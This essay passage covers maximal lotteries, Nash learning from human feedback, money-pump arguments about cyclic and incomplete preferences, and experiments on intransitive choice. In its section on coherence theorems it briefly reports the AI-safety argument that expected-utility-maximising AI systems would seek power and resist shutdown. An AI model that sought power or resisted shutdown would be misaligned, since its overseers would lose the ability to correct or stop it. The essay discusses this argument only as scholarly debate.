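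No rule that avoids randomness meets both conditions, given some technical requirements such as ties being rare. The Borda count meets the first but not the second, because duplicates of C can move B ahead of A. Random dictatorship also fails the second. If the two versions of C were the only options, every voter's preference between them would affect their chances, but when A and B are available too, only voters whose favourite is a version of C affect how the versions share C's chance. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both conditions.

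Their proof treats a group as a set of percentages, without a definite number of voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the same result for groups of any finite size, and shows that the result depends on an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite, other rules can meet both conditions, though their results are always close to maximal lotteries. An unlimited supply is a reasonable approximation for responses to a prompt, but less so for candidates in an election.

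### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

Weakening transitivity does little to avoid Arrow's result when the group can choose only among the original options. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and allow mixtures of the options. They keep Arrow's requirements that the group follow unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives, but replace the ban on dictators with the stronger requirement that everyone count equally. With at least five options, exactly one method meets these conditions. It compares mixtures by their average margins, so the best mixtures are the maximal lotteries.

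In one example of the method, 100 delegates must divide a national budget and have four proposals to choose from. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method selects a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. The delegates don't have to draw lots, because they can blend the proposals in these proportions. The resulting budget gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. The fourth proposal, D, gets no weight, and withdrawing it would not change the result. However, the method assumes that blending proposals neither adds to their value nor reduces it, so it cannot account for a department that needs a minimum sum to function.

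The method escapes Arrow's theorem only under a restrictive assumption, that each person prefers whichever gamble is more likely to give them the better result. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam would then have to prefer a 51% chance of Cardiff and a 49% chance of Amsterdam to a certain trip to Bangkok, however much they would hate Amsterdam. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their conditions do not allow for the strength of an individual's preferences.

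This way of comparing gambles can also give a person cyclic preferences over gambles when their ranking of the prizes is coherent. Suppose someone ranks four prizes a, b, c, d, and considers these gambles:

- Gamble 1 gives c for certain.
- Gamble 2 gives a with a 40% chance and otherwise d.
- Gamble 3 gives b with a 60% chance and otherwise d.

Gamble 1 has a 60% chance of giving a better prize than Gamble 2. Gamble 2 has a 40% chance of doing better than Gamble 3 and a 36% chance of doing worse, and they tie when both give d. Gamble 3 has a 60% chance of doing better than Gamble 1, so the three preferences form a cycle. Fishburn did not think the cycle counted against such theories. He compared rejecting intransitive preferences because they complicate matters to rejecting non-Euclidean geometry in physics.

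### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to training language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Developers can build one by prompting a language model to compare two responses, then training it further on people's choices. A preference model doesn't have to give each response a score, so it can learn all three majorities in a cycle.

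The next step is a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first response to the second. The aim is to find a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. This solution is a Nash equilibrium, so the method is called Nash learning from human feedback. Halpern and colleagues point out that for one prompt with a finite list of responses, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

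In practice, developers also penalise each player for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one they started with. If π is the first player, π′ the second and μ the reference model, the first player's payoff is

P(π over π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

P is the chance that a person prefers the first player's response, KL measures how far a model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and because the reference model may be known to be safe. The penalty also ensures exactly one equilibrium.

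However, the penalty can move the equilibrium far from the maximal lottery. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, the equilibrium with τ at 0.01 is about 41% A, 12% B and 47% C. With τ at 0.1, it is 46% A, 22% B and 32% C, so A, which has the highest Borda score, is again the most probable option.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. A model that always trains to beat its latest version may cycle from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Standard methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all the versions converges, and keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the current model against a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest version approaches the equilibrium, not just the average.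 When they trained models to summarise text, a blend with a weight of 0.125 to 0.375 on the reference model worked better as the opponent than either the current or the reference model alone.

Later work mostly keeps the same game but changes how the model is trained. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a model's shortfall by how badly it would lose to the strongest opposing model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to image generators, with one penalty for drifting from the reference model and another for moving too far from the previous version in a single step.

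Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, point out that simple repeated training may take very long to discover better responses, because the model learns only from comparisons between responses it already tends to write. They show that the resulting losses during training can grow exponentially as the penalty gets smaller, which matters here because the equilibrium is close to the maximal lottery only when the penalty is small. They propose a method that searches deliberately for informative responses.

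### Random answers to serious questions

Brandl and colleagues accept that few people would want a lottery to decide a presidential election, but think random choice is more acceptable for small decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next. Over many such decisions, everyone gets a fair share of influence. They point out that maximal lotteries involve chance only when no option beats all the others. Even then, usually only a few options have any chance of being chosen. In simulations with up to 30 options, the average was fewer than four.

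Language models already generate text partly at random, so choosing between responses at random would not be a big change. Random choice is harmless for a light poem, but much harder to accept when two patients describe the same condition and get opposite advice about an operation, particularly as each may ask only once.

Drawing lots does not satisfy the majority either. If the lottery selects A in the three-option example, 55 people would still prefer C. Defenders of the lottery can reply that it gave C's supporters a chance of getting C, and they would have had none if someone had just picked A.

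One can also use the lottery without drawing from it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates AI systems by pairwise votes and treats every system with a positive probability as one of the best. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) finds a separate set of winners for each prompt, task or group of users. A chatbot could likewise present A, B and C together, but that answer would be a fourth option, which people might like less than any of the three.

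### Whether unbeaten means good

A maximal lottery protects the group against the strongest possible rival, but this can mean giving up a large advantage over a weaker one. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to A. A beats B overwhelmingly and almost ties with C, so most people would probably pick A. But the margins are 0.80, 0.02 and 0.02, so the maximal lottery gives C a probability of about 95%. Always picking A would guarantee at least 49% support against any rival. The lottery raises this guarantee to 50% but gives up nearly all of A's advantage over B.

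Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, similarly criticise Nash learning, calling it "intrinsically more pessimistic" than training on a reward. Their alternative, which has no opponent, starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, drawn so that responses people prefer to the current one are more likely. After many steps, the probability of each response settles. In the original three-option example, if the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and the method measures preferences by their log odds, the probabilities settle at about 40% for A and 30% each for B and C.

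The two approaches are more similar than this suggests. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first round of either method gives nearly the same result as training on a reward equal to each response's average advantage. The cyclic part affects the result only from the second round onwards.

Supporters of maximal lotteries can answer that other methods need an assumption about which rivals matter. A's average support is high in the 90-51-51 example because the average gives B as much weight as C. If nobody would propose B, A's victory over B matters little. The lottery needs no such assumption, so it suits cases where the alternatives are hard to predict. When a developer knows which responses people are likely to compare, so much caution is harder to justify. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also limits the problem. If that model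 gives all three options equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A about 50% and C about 44%.

Even a cautious rule like the maximal lottery will choose a dangerous response to a medical question if all the responses are dangerous, because pairwise comparisons contain no information about whether any response is acceptable. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model have the same limitation, since only the differences between them matter.

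### Changes in the options and the population

Maximal lotteries depend less on the set of options than Borda scores do. Adding the universally disliked option D to the three-option example does not change the lottery, and adding exact copies of C only splits C's 50% among them. A preference model partly shares this advantage. Munos and colleagues note that, with enough data, its prediction for a pair of responses does not depend on which other responses were in the training data, whereas a reward model's scores do.

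According to Halpern and colleagues, adding a near-duplicate can still change the lottery, however small the difference. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. If someone then rewords B slightly, and 50.1% prefer the new version to A while most also prefer it to the original B, the lottery always picks the reworded B. Any rule that follows majorities has this problem when the vote is nearly tied, and language models can easily produce many slightly different versions of the same answer.

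Small changes in the population can have effects just as large. Khalaf and colleagues imagine three AI models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, 80% prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 1 to Model 3, and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that 80% prefer Model 3 to Model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers make up 51% of users, a majority prefers Model 1 to each of the others, so it gets all the probability. If their share falls to 49%, Models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each.

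Munos and colleagues, by contrast, give an example where their method is more stable than a reward model. Three kinds of people each have one firm preference, and together these form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium is a lottery that gives the three responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, while a model that maximises reward always gives the same response. A slight change in the size of the groups can make the reward-maximising model switch entirely to another response, but barely affects the lottery. Both examples are correct. The lottery changes gradually as long as the cycle remains, but can jump when a majority reverses and the cycle appears or disappears.

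Choosing Model 1 for its narrow overall victory would also go against the 80% of Spanish speakers who prefer Model 3. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result in any group. In their example, the robust lottery uses Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 the rest. It wins at least 40% of comparisons with any rival in every group, whereas Model 1 alone wins only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

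They also tested the idea on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. The robust lottery split the probability among four models and did better in the worst-off group.

A robust lottery is even more cautious than an ordinary one, and someone has to decide which groups it protects. Dividing users by language helps Spanish speakers as a group, but not the 20% of them who prefer Model 1 to Model 3.

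## Whether rationality requires transitive preferences

A person or group with cyclic preferences can choose by drawing lots, without removing the cycle. Many decision theorists think a person should remove it anyway, because they consider cyclic preferences irrational. Their main argument is the money pump.

### The department head's offers

The classic example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can have one of three jobs:

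- Job A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year.
- Job B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- Job C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

He prefers A to B and B to C because each time the higher rank is worth more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

Davidson and colleagues first object that these preferences make a rational choice impossible, since Mr. S. prefers some other job to each of the three. They then describe a department head who knows his preferences and charges $25 for each change of job. In their story Mr. S. starts with C, but the scheme works from any starting point. If he starts with A, it goes as follows:

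| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $25 |
| 2 | C | B | $50 |
| 3 | B | A | $75 |

Each trade gets him a job he prefers to the one he gives up, even after the fee. But he ends with the job he started with and $75 less, and the department head can then offer him the same trades again.

The argument assumes that his preferences stay the same throughout. If he changed his mind about A and C along the way, his choices would form a circle even though he had a ranking at every moment.

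### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that Mr. S. could see what was coming. This assumes he knows all three offers in advance, which is fair because losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. He can then use backward induction, predicting his choice at the last offer and working back from there. At the third offer he would hold B and pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and $75 poorer, while refusing it would leave him with C and $25 poorer. He prefers the latter, so he would refuse. The first offer then amounts to C for $25, which he prefers to keeping his current job, A, so he makes that trade and no others.

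Many philosophers took this to refute the argument, until Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on people who look ahead. The exploiter simply repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to three offers in all. To keep things simple, suppose that only the trade from B to A costs money. In the last round Mr. S. would accept whatever trade he was offered, because each gives him something he prefers. The earlier rounds then work out as follows:

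- If he holds C in the second round, trading leads to A minus the fee and refusing leads to B. He would trade.
- If he still holds A in the second round, trading leads to B and refusing leads to C. He would trade.
- In the first round, trading therefore leads to A minus the fee and refusing leads to B. He trades.

He goes on to make all three trades and pays for a job he could have kept for nothing.

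This pump depends on Mr. S. predicting what he would do after refusing the first offer. But by his own reasoning that refusal would be irrational, and someone who has just made an irrational choice has less reason to trust himself to choose well next time. If he might choose irrationally later, his predictions fail.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the money first:

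```
Mr. S. holds A.

1. Pay $25 to keep A and hear no more offers?
   |-- yes: A, minus $25
   |-- no:  2. Swap A for B?
               |-- yes: B
               |-- no:  3. Swap A for C?
                           |-- yes: C
                           |-- no:  A
```

He would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus $25 and B, so he pays the $25. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

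In this pump, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument doesn't require Mr. S. to trust his own rationality after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. He would then reach the second offer still trusting himself to choose rationally. If refusing that offer were rational too, he would expect to choose rationally at the third and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A minus $25 to B, refusing the first offer is irrational too, contrary to the supposition.

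The loss can be large. If a difference of one cent never changes his preferences, however much he has already paid, the exploiter can make a list of about a hundred million offers. Counting back from the end, the offers are C for one cent, B for two cents, A for three cents and so on, up to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, he accepts the first offer.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out what the upfront pump has to assume:

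- Someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small cost.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- People who have made no irrational choice so far will choose rationally, and will trust themselves to go on doing so.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, and not on what the person turned down earlier.
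- Someone really could face this series of offers.
- If preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The pump with repeated offers needs a stronger version of the third assumption, in which people keep choosing rationally and trusting themselves even after an irrational choice. The department head's original scheme needs neither version, but it works only on people who treat each offer as if it were the last.

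### Ways to escape

Paying the $25 is sensible given what Mr. S. prefers, because refusing would leave him with B. Gustafsson therefore blames the preferences rather than the choice. Anyone defending the preferences has to reject one of the assumptions.

One defence of cyclic preferences is that preferences depend on the menu. Mr. S.'s preference between two jobs shows what he would choose if only those two were on offer, and he may use another rule for three. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still make a reasonable choice from all the options in it, perhaps because all are equally acceptable, and vicious if they cannot. If Mr. S.'s cycle is benign, he can reasonably choose one of the three jobs, contrary to the complaint that he has nothing to choose. This doesn't protect him from the money pumps, though, because each decision in them is between two options.

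Mr. S. might also say that A at a price is a different and worse outcome when he could have had A for nothing, so he can prefer B to it and refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that Mr. S. knows he would swap the free job at a later offer, so it is already lost to him, and that caring about lost opportunities for their own sake is irrational. Supporters of regret theory will find this reply too quick, because in their theory people care a great deal about what they could have had.

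Resolute choice, a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen, means making a plan and keeping to it. If Mr. S. resolves to refuse every offer and does so, he keeps A and pays nothing. But at the third offer he can swap A for C at no cost, and he prefers C. Gustafsson asks how the plan could stop him. If he refuses while still preferring to accept, he chooses against everything he cares about at that moment. If the plan has changed his preferences, they are no longer cyclic, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan has made him unable to accept, he has in effect bound himself in advance, which was not one of his options.

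A defender of resolute choice could reply that people often benefit from keeping to their plans against temptation. But a temptation is usually something the person would rather not give in to, whereas Mr. S. already preferred C to A when he made the plan. The dispute is about whether rationality applies to each choice or to the whole series. Rabinowicz suggests that it applies to each choice, and so denies that anyone must be resolute, though he accepts that a resolute person cannot be exploited.

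Some philosophers reject backward induction instead. Arif Ahmed proposes avoiding, where possible, any option that could lead to a result one would not have picked from the full list. Mr. S. would not pick A minus $25 from a list that includes A, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers with a pump in which Mr. S. cannot avoid such results. In a version with fees like the department head's, Mr. S. has a ticket that will give him one of the three jobs by a fair draw, and the exploiter offers to go away for $25. If Mr. S. refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $50, the job he prefers to the one he drew. He would accept that offer whichever job he drew. Refusing therefore gives him an equal chance of each job and a loss of $50, while paying gives him the same chances and a loss of $25. He would rather keep the ticket and pay nothing, but he knows he would accept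 the later offer, so he pays the $25.

The same scheme works on the shopper who rolls a die to choose among her ornament boxes. She has no reason to change anything before the roll, but after it she would pay to swap whichever box she got. She would therefore pay in advance to keep anyone from offering her the swap.

Finally, one can accept that money pumps work but deny that they show anything about rationality. Rabinowicz takes this view, although he invented the first pump that works on people with foresight. He compares cyclic preferences with a mismatch between what people believe now and what they expect to believe later. A persistent bookmaker can exploit both, and he doubts that being exploitable proves irrationality in either case. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) discusses the older objection that people can protect themselves from exploitation without correcting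 whatever is wrong with their preferences, and argues that a version of the pump designed to avoid this objection fails.

Gustafsson uses the money pump as a test of preferences, and does not claim that cycles harm people or that anyone is likely to meet such an exploiter. He thinks something is wrong with preferences that would force someone to behave irrationally in some possible situation, even if it never arises, because being rational should not depend on luck. The argument relies mostly on this assumption. Someone who rejects it can regard a cycle as a practical weakness and deal with it by avoiding people who would exploit it.

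What counts as failing the test also matters, because even ordinary preferences can cost people money in strange enough situations. For example, you might face an endless series of offers that each add to your money, but if you accept them all, you have to give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Someone who simply prefers more money to less must therefore pass up a sure gain, but can still avoid paying for nothing. Gustafsson concludes that only exploitation is a sign of irrationality. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a puzzle in which a person with cyclic preferences turns down free money. By Gustafsson's standard, this puzzle is weaker evidence against cyclic preferences than the upfront pump.

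### Failures of transitivity without a cycle

Preferences can be intransitive without forming a cycle. Someone who likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. The upfront money pump does not work on them, because it needs a strict preference at every step.

Gustafsson creates the missing preferences by adding small costs. In the coffee example, suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost one cent and three lumps cost two cents. If the person was indifferent between neighbouring cups, they now prefer the cheaper one, so they prefer one lump to two and two lumps to three. They still prefer three lumps to one because they can taste the difference, so their preferences form a cycle that a money pump can again exploit. However, a small cost may not create a preference between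 options the person cannot compare, so this argument for transitivity requires complete preferences.

### The pump against gaps

The usual money-pump argument against incomplete preferences comes from Ruth Chang. In Raz's example, someone has no preference between a legal career and a career in music. They would prefer the legal career if it paid $1,000 a year more than it does now, but they still have no preference between that better-paid version and music. They might swap the better-paid legal job for the music job, and then swap that for the original legal job. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost the person $1,000 a year.

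Nothing forces the person to make these swaps, so a would-be exploiter may end up having given up the job in music for the legal one and collected no money. A cautious person can also avoid the risk by refusing the first swap. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, and then designs a pump that exploits it. Suppose the person holds the legal job, has no preference between law and music, and would still have none if either cost up to $2,000. An exploiter makes four offers, each only if the person refuses the one before:

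| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus $1,000 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Law, minus $2,000 | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Music | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | Music, minus $1,000 | Law |

At the fourth offer, the person might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving them with music minus $1,000, and the best possible result, law, is no better in their view than the music they would give up. A cautious person takes the music. The second offer is then a choice between law minus $2,000 and music, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2,000, and they don't prefer either possible result to law minus $1,000. So a cautious person accepts the first offer and pays $1,000 for the law job they already had.

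In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a policy that avoids all such pumps: never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it can safely refuse the first offer. After turning down law minus $1,000, they will not accept law minus $2,000. If they then turn down music, they will not accept music minus $1,000. They end up with either law or music and have paid nothing.

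The policy never requires anyone to act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive and they know what offers are coming. Suppose someone has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires Z. This goes against a preference only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and someone who knew that both later options were worse than X would have taken X.

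Gustafsson considers a related rule, which is to keep to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He objects that it gives past decisions a weight they don't deserve. Someone facing the fourth offer has no preference between law and music minus $1,000, and can no longer choose the music option they turned down, so he asks what would be irrational about taking music minus $1,000. If taking it would not be irrational, he thinks the person should guard against doing so, even if they are certain they never would.

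That last step is hard to accept, because someone who knows they will keep to the policy would be paying $1,000 to prevent something that will not happen. The policy is also easier to defend than resolute choice in Mr. S.'s case, where he has to refuse a job he wants more than his current one. A person with a gap only needs a way to settle a choice their preferences leave open, and remembering what they turned down is better than tossing a coin.

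### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley wrote the essay because of a prediction that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. For about fifteen years, people working on AI safety had supported this prediction by citing "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. They reasoned that advanced AI systems would not make such mistakes. Many of them also thought that agents that maximise expected utility would seek power and resist being shut down.

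According to Thornley, no theorem shows that agents without coherent preferences are liable to pursue strategies that are worse than others available to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover what happens to agents whose preferences violate its four conditions. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they place conditions on beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps are not theorems, since they depend on assumptions that may be false.

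Some critics replied that this dispute is only about words, because one could combine the complete class theorem with money pumps for completeness and transitivity to get the desired result. That is true only if the money pump for completeness works. A better objection is that the policy fills the gaps in a person's preferences without calling the additions preferences. If someone will always choose music over the worse-paid legal job from now on, this is not obviously different from preferring music.

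Following the policy does differ from having complete preferences, because the policy depends on what the person has turned down. Someone who has never turned down the better-paid legal job might take either of the same two jobs. But the objection is partly right about predictions. Within a single series of offers, an agent that follows the policy may behave just like one with complete preferences, and only its behaviour across several series would show the gaps in its preferences.

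Gustafsson and Thornley are also answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what a capable machine would do, and such a machine could follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it. The policy doesn't help Mr. S. either, because the proof that it is harmless assumes transitive strict preferences. Gustafsson's argument against strict cycles, meanwhile, does not assume completeness. So one can consistently hold that rational people may have gaps in their preferences but not cycles, and this seems the best reading of the arguments on both sides.

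### Removing someone else's cycle

Even if Gustafsson is right that Mr. S. should not have his cycle, someone choosing a job for him learns very little from this, because the money pump does not show which of the three preferences is wrong. Reversing any one of them would protect him equally well, and each reversal would put a different job at the top. The argument gives Mr. S. a reason to think again about rank and salary, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to decide for him.

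An assistant could protect him without changing what he wants, if he told it to turn down any exchange that would take him back to a job he has already given up. Gustafsson says the original problem gave him no such way to bind himself in advance, but an assistant would provide one. The assistant has no desire of its own for C, so it can follow the instruction without acting against its preferences.

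A group can lose by trading in a cycle even if each member has a coherent ranking. If the hundred people whose majorities form a cycle hold A and vote on each offer, they will swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A at a small cost to everyone, as long as the cost is too small to change the vote. All hundred would rather have kept A for free. To avoid the loss, they need a better procedure, such as deciding in advance how many votes to hold.

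An assistant acting for someone with gaps in their preferences can use Thornley's policy. It has to remember which options it has declined and know which remaining options are worse than one of them. If it has turned down the better-paid legal job, it should not later accept the worse-paid one, but it never has to decide whether the person prefers law to music.

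## Whether one person's cycles are noise

A money pump works only on someone whose preferences really are cyclic. Mr. S. states his preferences, but experimenters have to infer them from choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether the cycles in these choices reflect people's preferences or only this variation. Most of the evidence comes from choices between small gambles.

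### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose, using these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences between the discs. They would choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But they would notice the large difference between a and e, and take e. This is the same shortcut as in the example of the three job applicants, which also comes from Tversky's paper.

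Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly chose this way in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, these eight made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

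To allow for variation, Tversky counted a subject as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a subject who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight subjects violated this condition, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five of them. In an interview afterwards, one subject described the shortcut precisely. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

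Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were, so he selected both the gambles and the subjects to produce them. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the gaps between the chances of winning were twice as wide.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. When a subject's choices break the condition, the closest pattern that satisfies it has some choice probabilities at exactly 50%. This puts the pattern on the boundary of the condition, where the standard test Tversky used is not valid. With a corrected test, only one of the eight subjects broke the condition significantly. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Violations of transitive preference* that later, more accurate methods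 raise the number to three.

### Errors that favour one direction

Tversky also argued that random choices should produce cycles equally often in both directions. Economists testing regret theory, which allows cycles in only one direction, used the same reasoning. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) designed an experiment to exclude other causes of cycles, such as people using different mental processes to choose between bets and to price them. They still found systematic cycles, in a pattern consistent with regret theory.

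However, errors can produce cycles in one direction more often than the other, even when they are equally likely on every pair. Someone who ranks A above B above C and makes an error one time in ten will choose in a cycle 9% of the time. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A takes one error and happens 8.1% of the time. The opposite cycle takes two errors and happens 0.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic could explain the results of Starmer and Sugden's experiment, in which about 12% of participants formed the cycle that regret theory predicts and about 2% formed the opposite one. If everyone had ranked the certain £4 first, the £8 gamble second and the £18 gamble third, an error rate of 17% would produce almost exactly these figures. Participants are unlikely to have all shared this ranking, and those with the reverse ranking would mostly produce the opposite cycle. But a difference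 in frequency between the two cycles is not enough to rule out noise.

In *Intransitive cycles*, Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) tested this explanation with two new experiments. They estimated how often people make errors and what share of people truly hold each pattern of preferences. A model that allowed some people to have truly cyclic preferences fitted no better than one that allowed only transitive preferences, so they attributed the cycles to random error.

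Their model needed some error rates above 25%. At 25%, someone who answers the same question twice will contradict themselves 37.5% of the time, so it is doubtful that "error" is the right word. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) adds that the model had too many unknowns for the data to determine, and that it assumed transitivity to estimate the errors.

### One person with several rankings

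People's choices may also vary because what they want changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who repeatedly offers his supervisor a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The student concludes that her preferences are cyclic.

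In fact, she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. These are the three voters' rankings in the Condorcet paradox, but here one person holds them on different days. Her choices across the three days violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she has a coherent ranking every time she chooses.

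Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking without ties agrees with at least one of them and at most two, since agreeing with all three or none would be a cycle. If someone always chooses by some ranking, whichever it is at the time, the three shares must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2

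where p(A, B) is the share of the time they choose A over B. The supervisor's shares add up to exactly 2. Another supervisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. This one satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the majority choices rank A above B above C. But the shares add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Tversky's first subject chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These shares add up to 2.15, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so chance could easily explain the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight subjects violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one subject's violations were statistically significant.

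They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose from an updated version of Tversky's gambles, from gambles that all had the same average winnings, and from gambles for prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Each student made 818 choices. Only one student broke the triangle inequality significantly, and did so with both sets of cash gambles. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among the 54 sets of choices. The experiment was large enough to find violations, since in simulations the test detected 77% of randomly generated patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce.

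This is strong evidence that mixtures of rankings can account for most people's choices between such gambles, but it does not show that people choose that way. Choices that break the triangle inequality do not prove that preferences are cyclic either. Someone who always ranks A above B above C, but makes errors 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, would choose exactly like the second supervisor.

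### Asking the same question twice

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but objects that the triangle inequality can miss them. In Birnbaum's example, two people each answer the three questions in 100 separate rounds:

| Answers in one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
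| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

Person 1 gives a coherent ranking in every round, while Person 2 gives a cycle in every round. Yet both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell them apart, we need to know which answers each person gave in the same round. This is no longer possible for Tversky's experiment, because the surviving records contain only the totals.

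Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a round but may change between rounds. The experimenter asks the same question twice in each round, with other questions in between. Under the model, any difference between the two answers must come from error. If each answer has a chance e of being an error, the person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who contradicts themselves in 18% of rounds therefore has an error rate of 10%. Repeating the question gives a separate estimate of the error rate, which Sopher and Gigliotti lacked.

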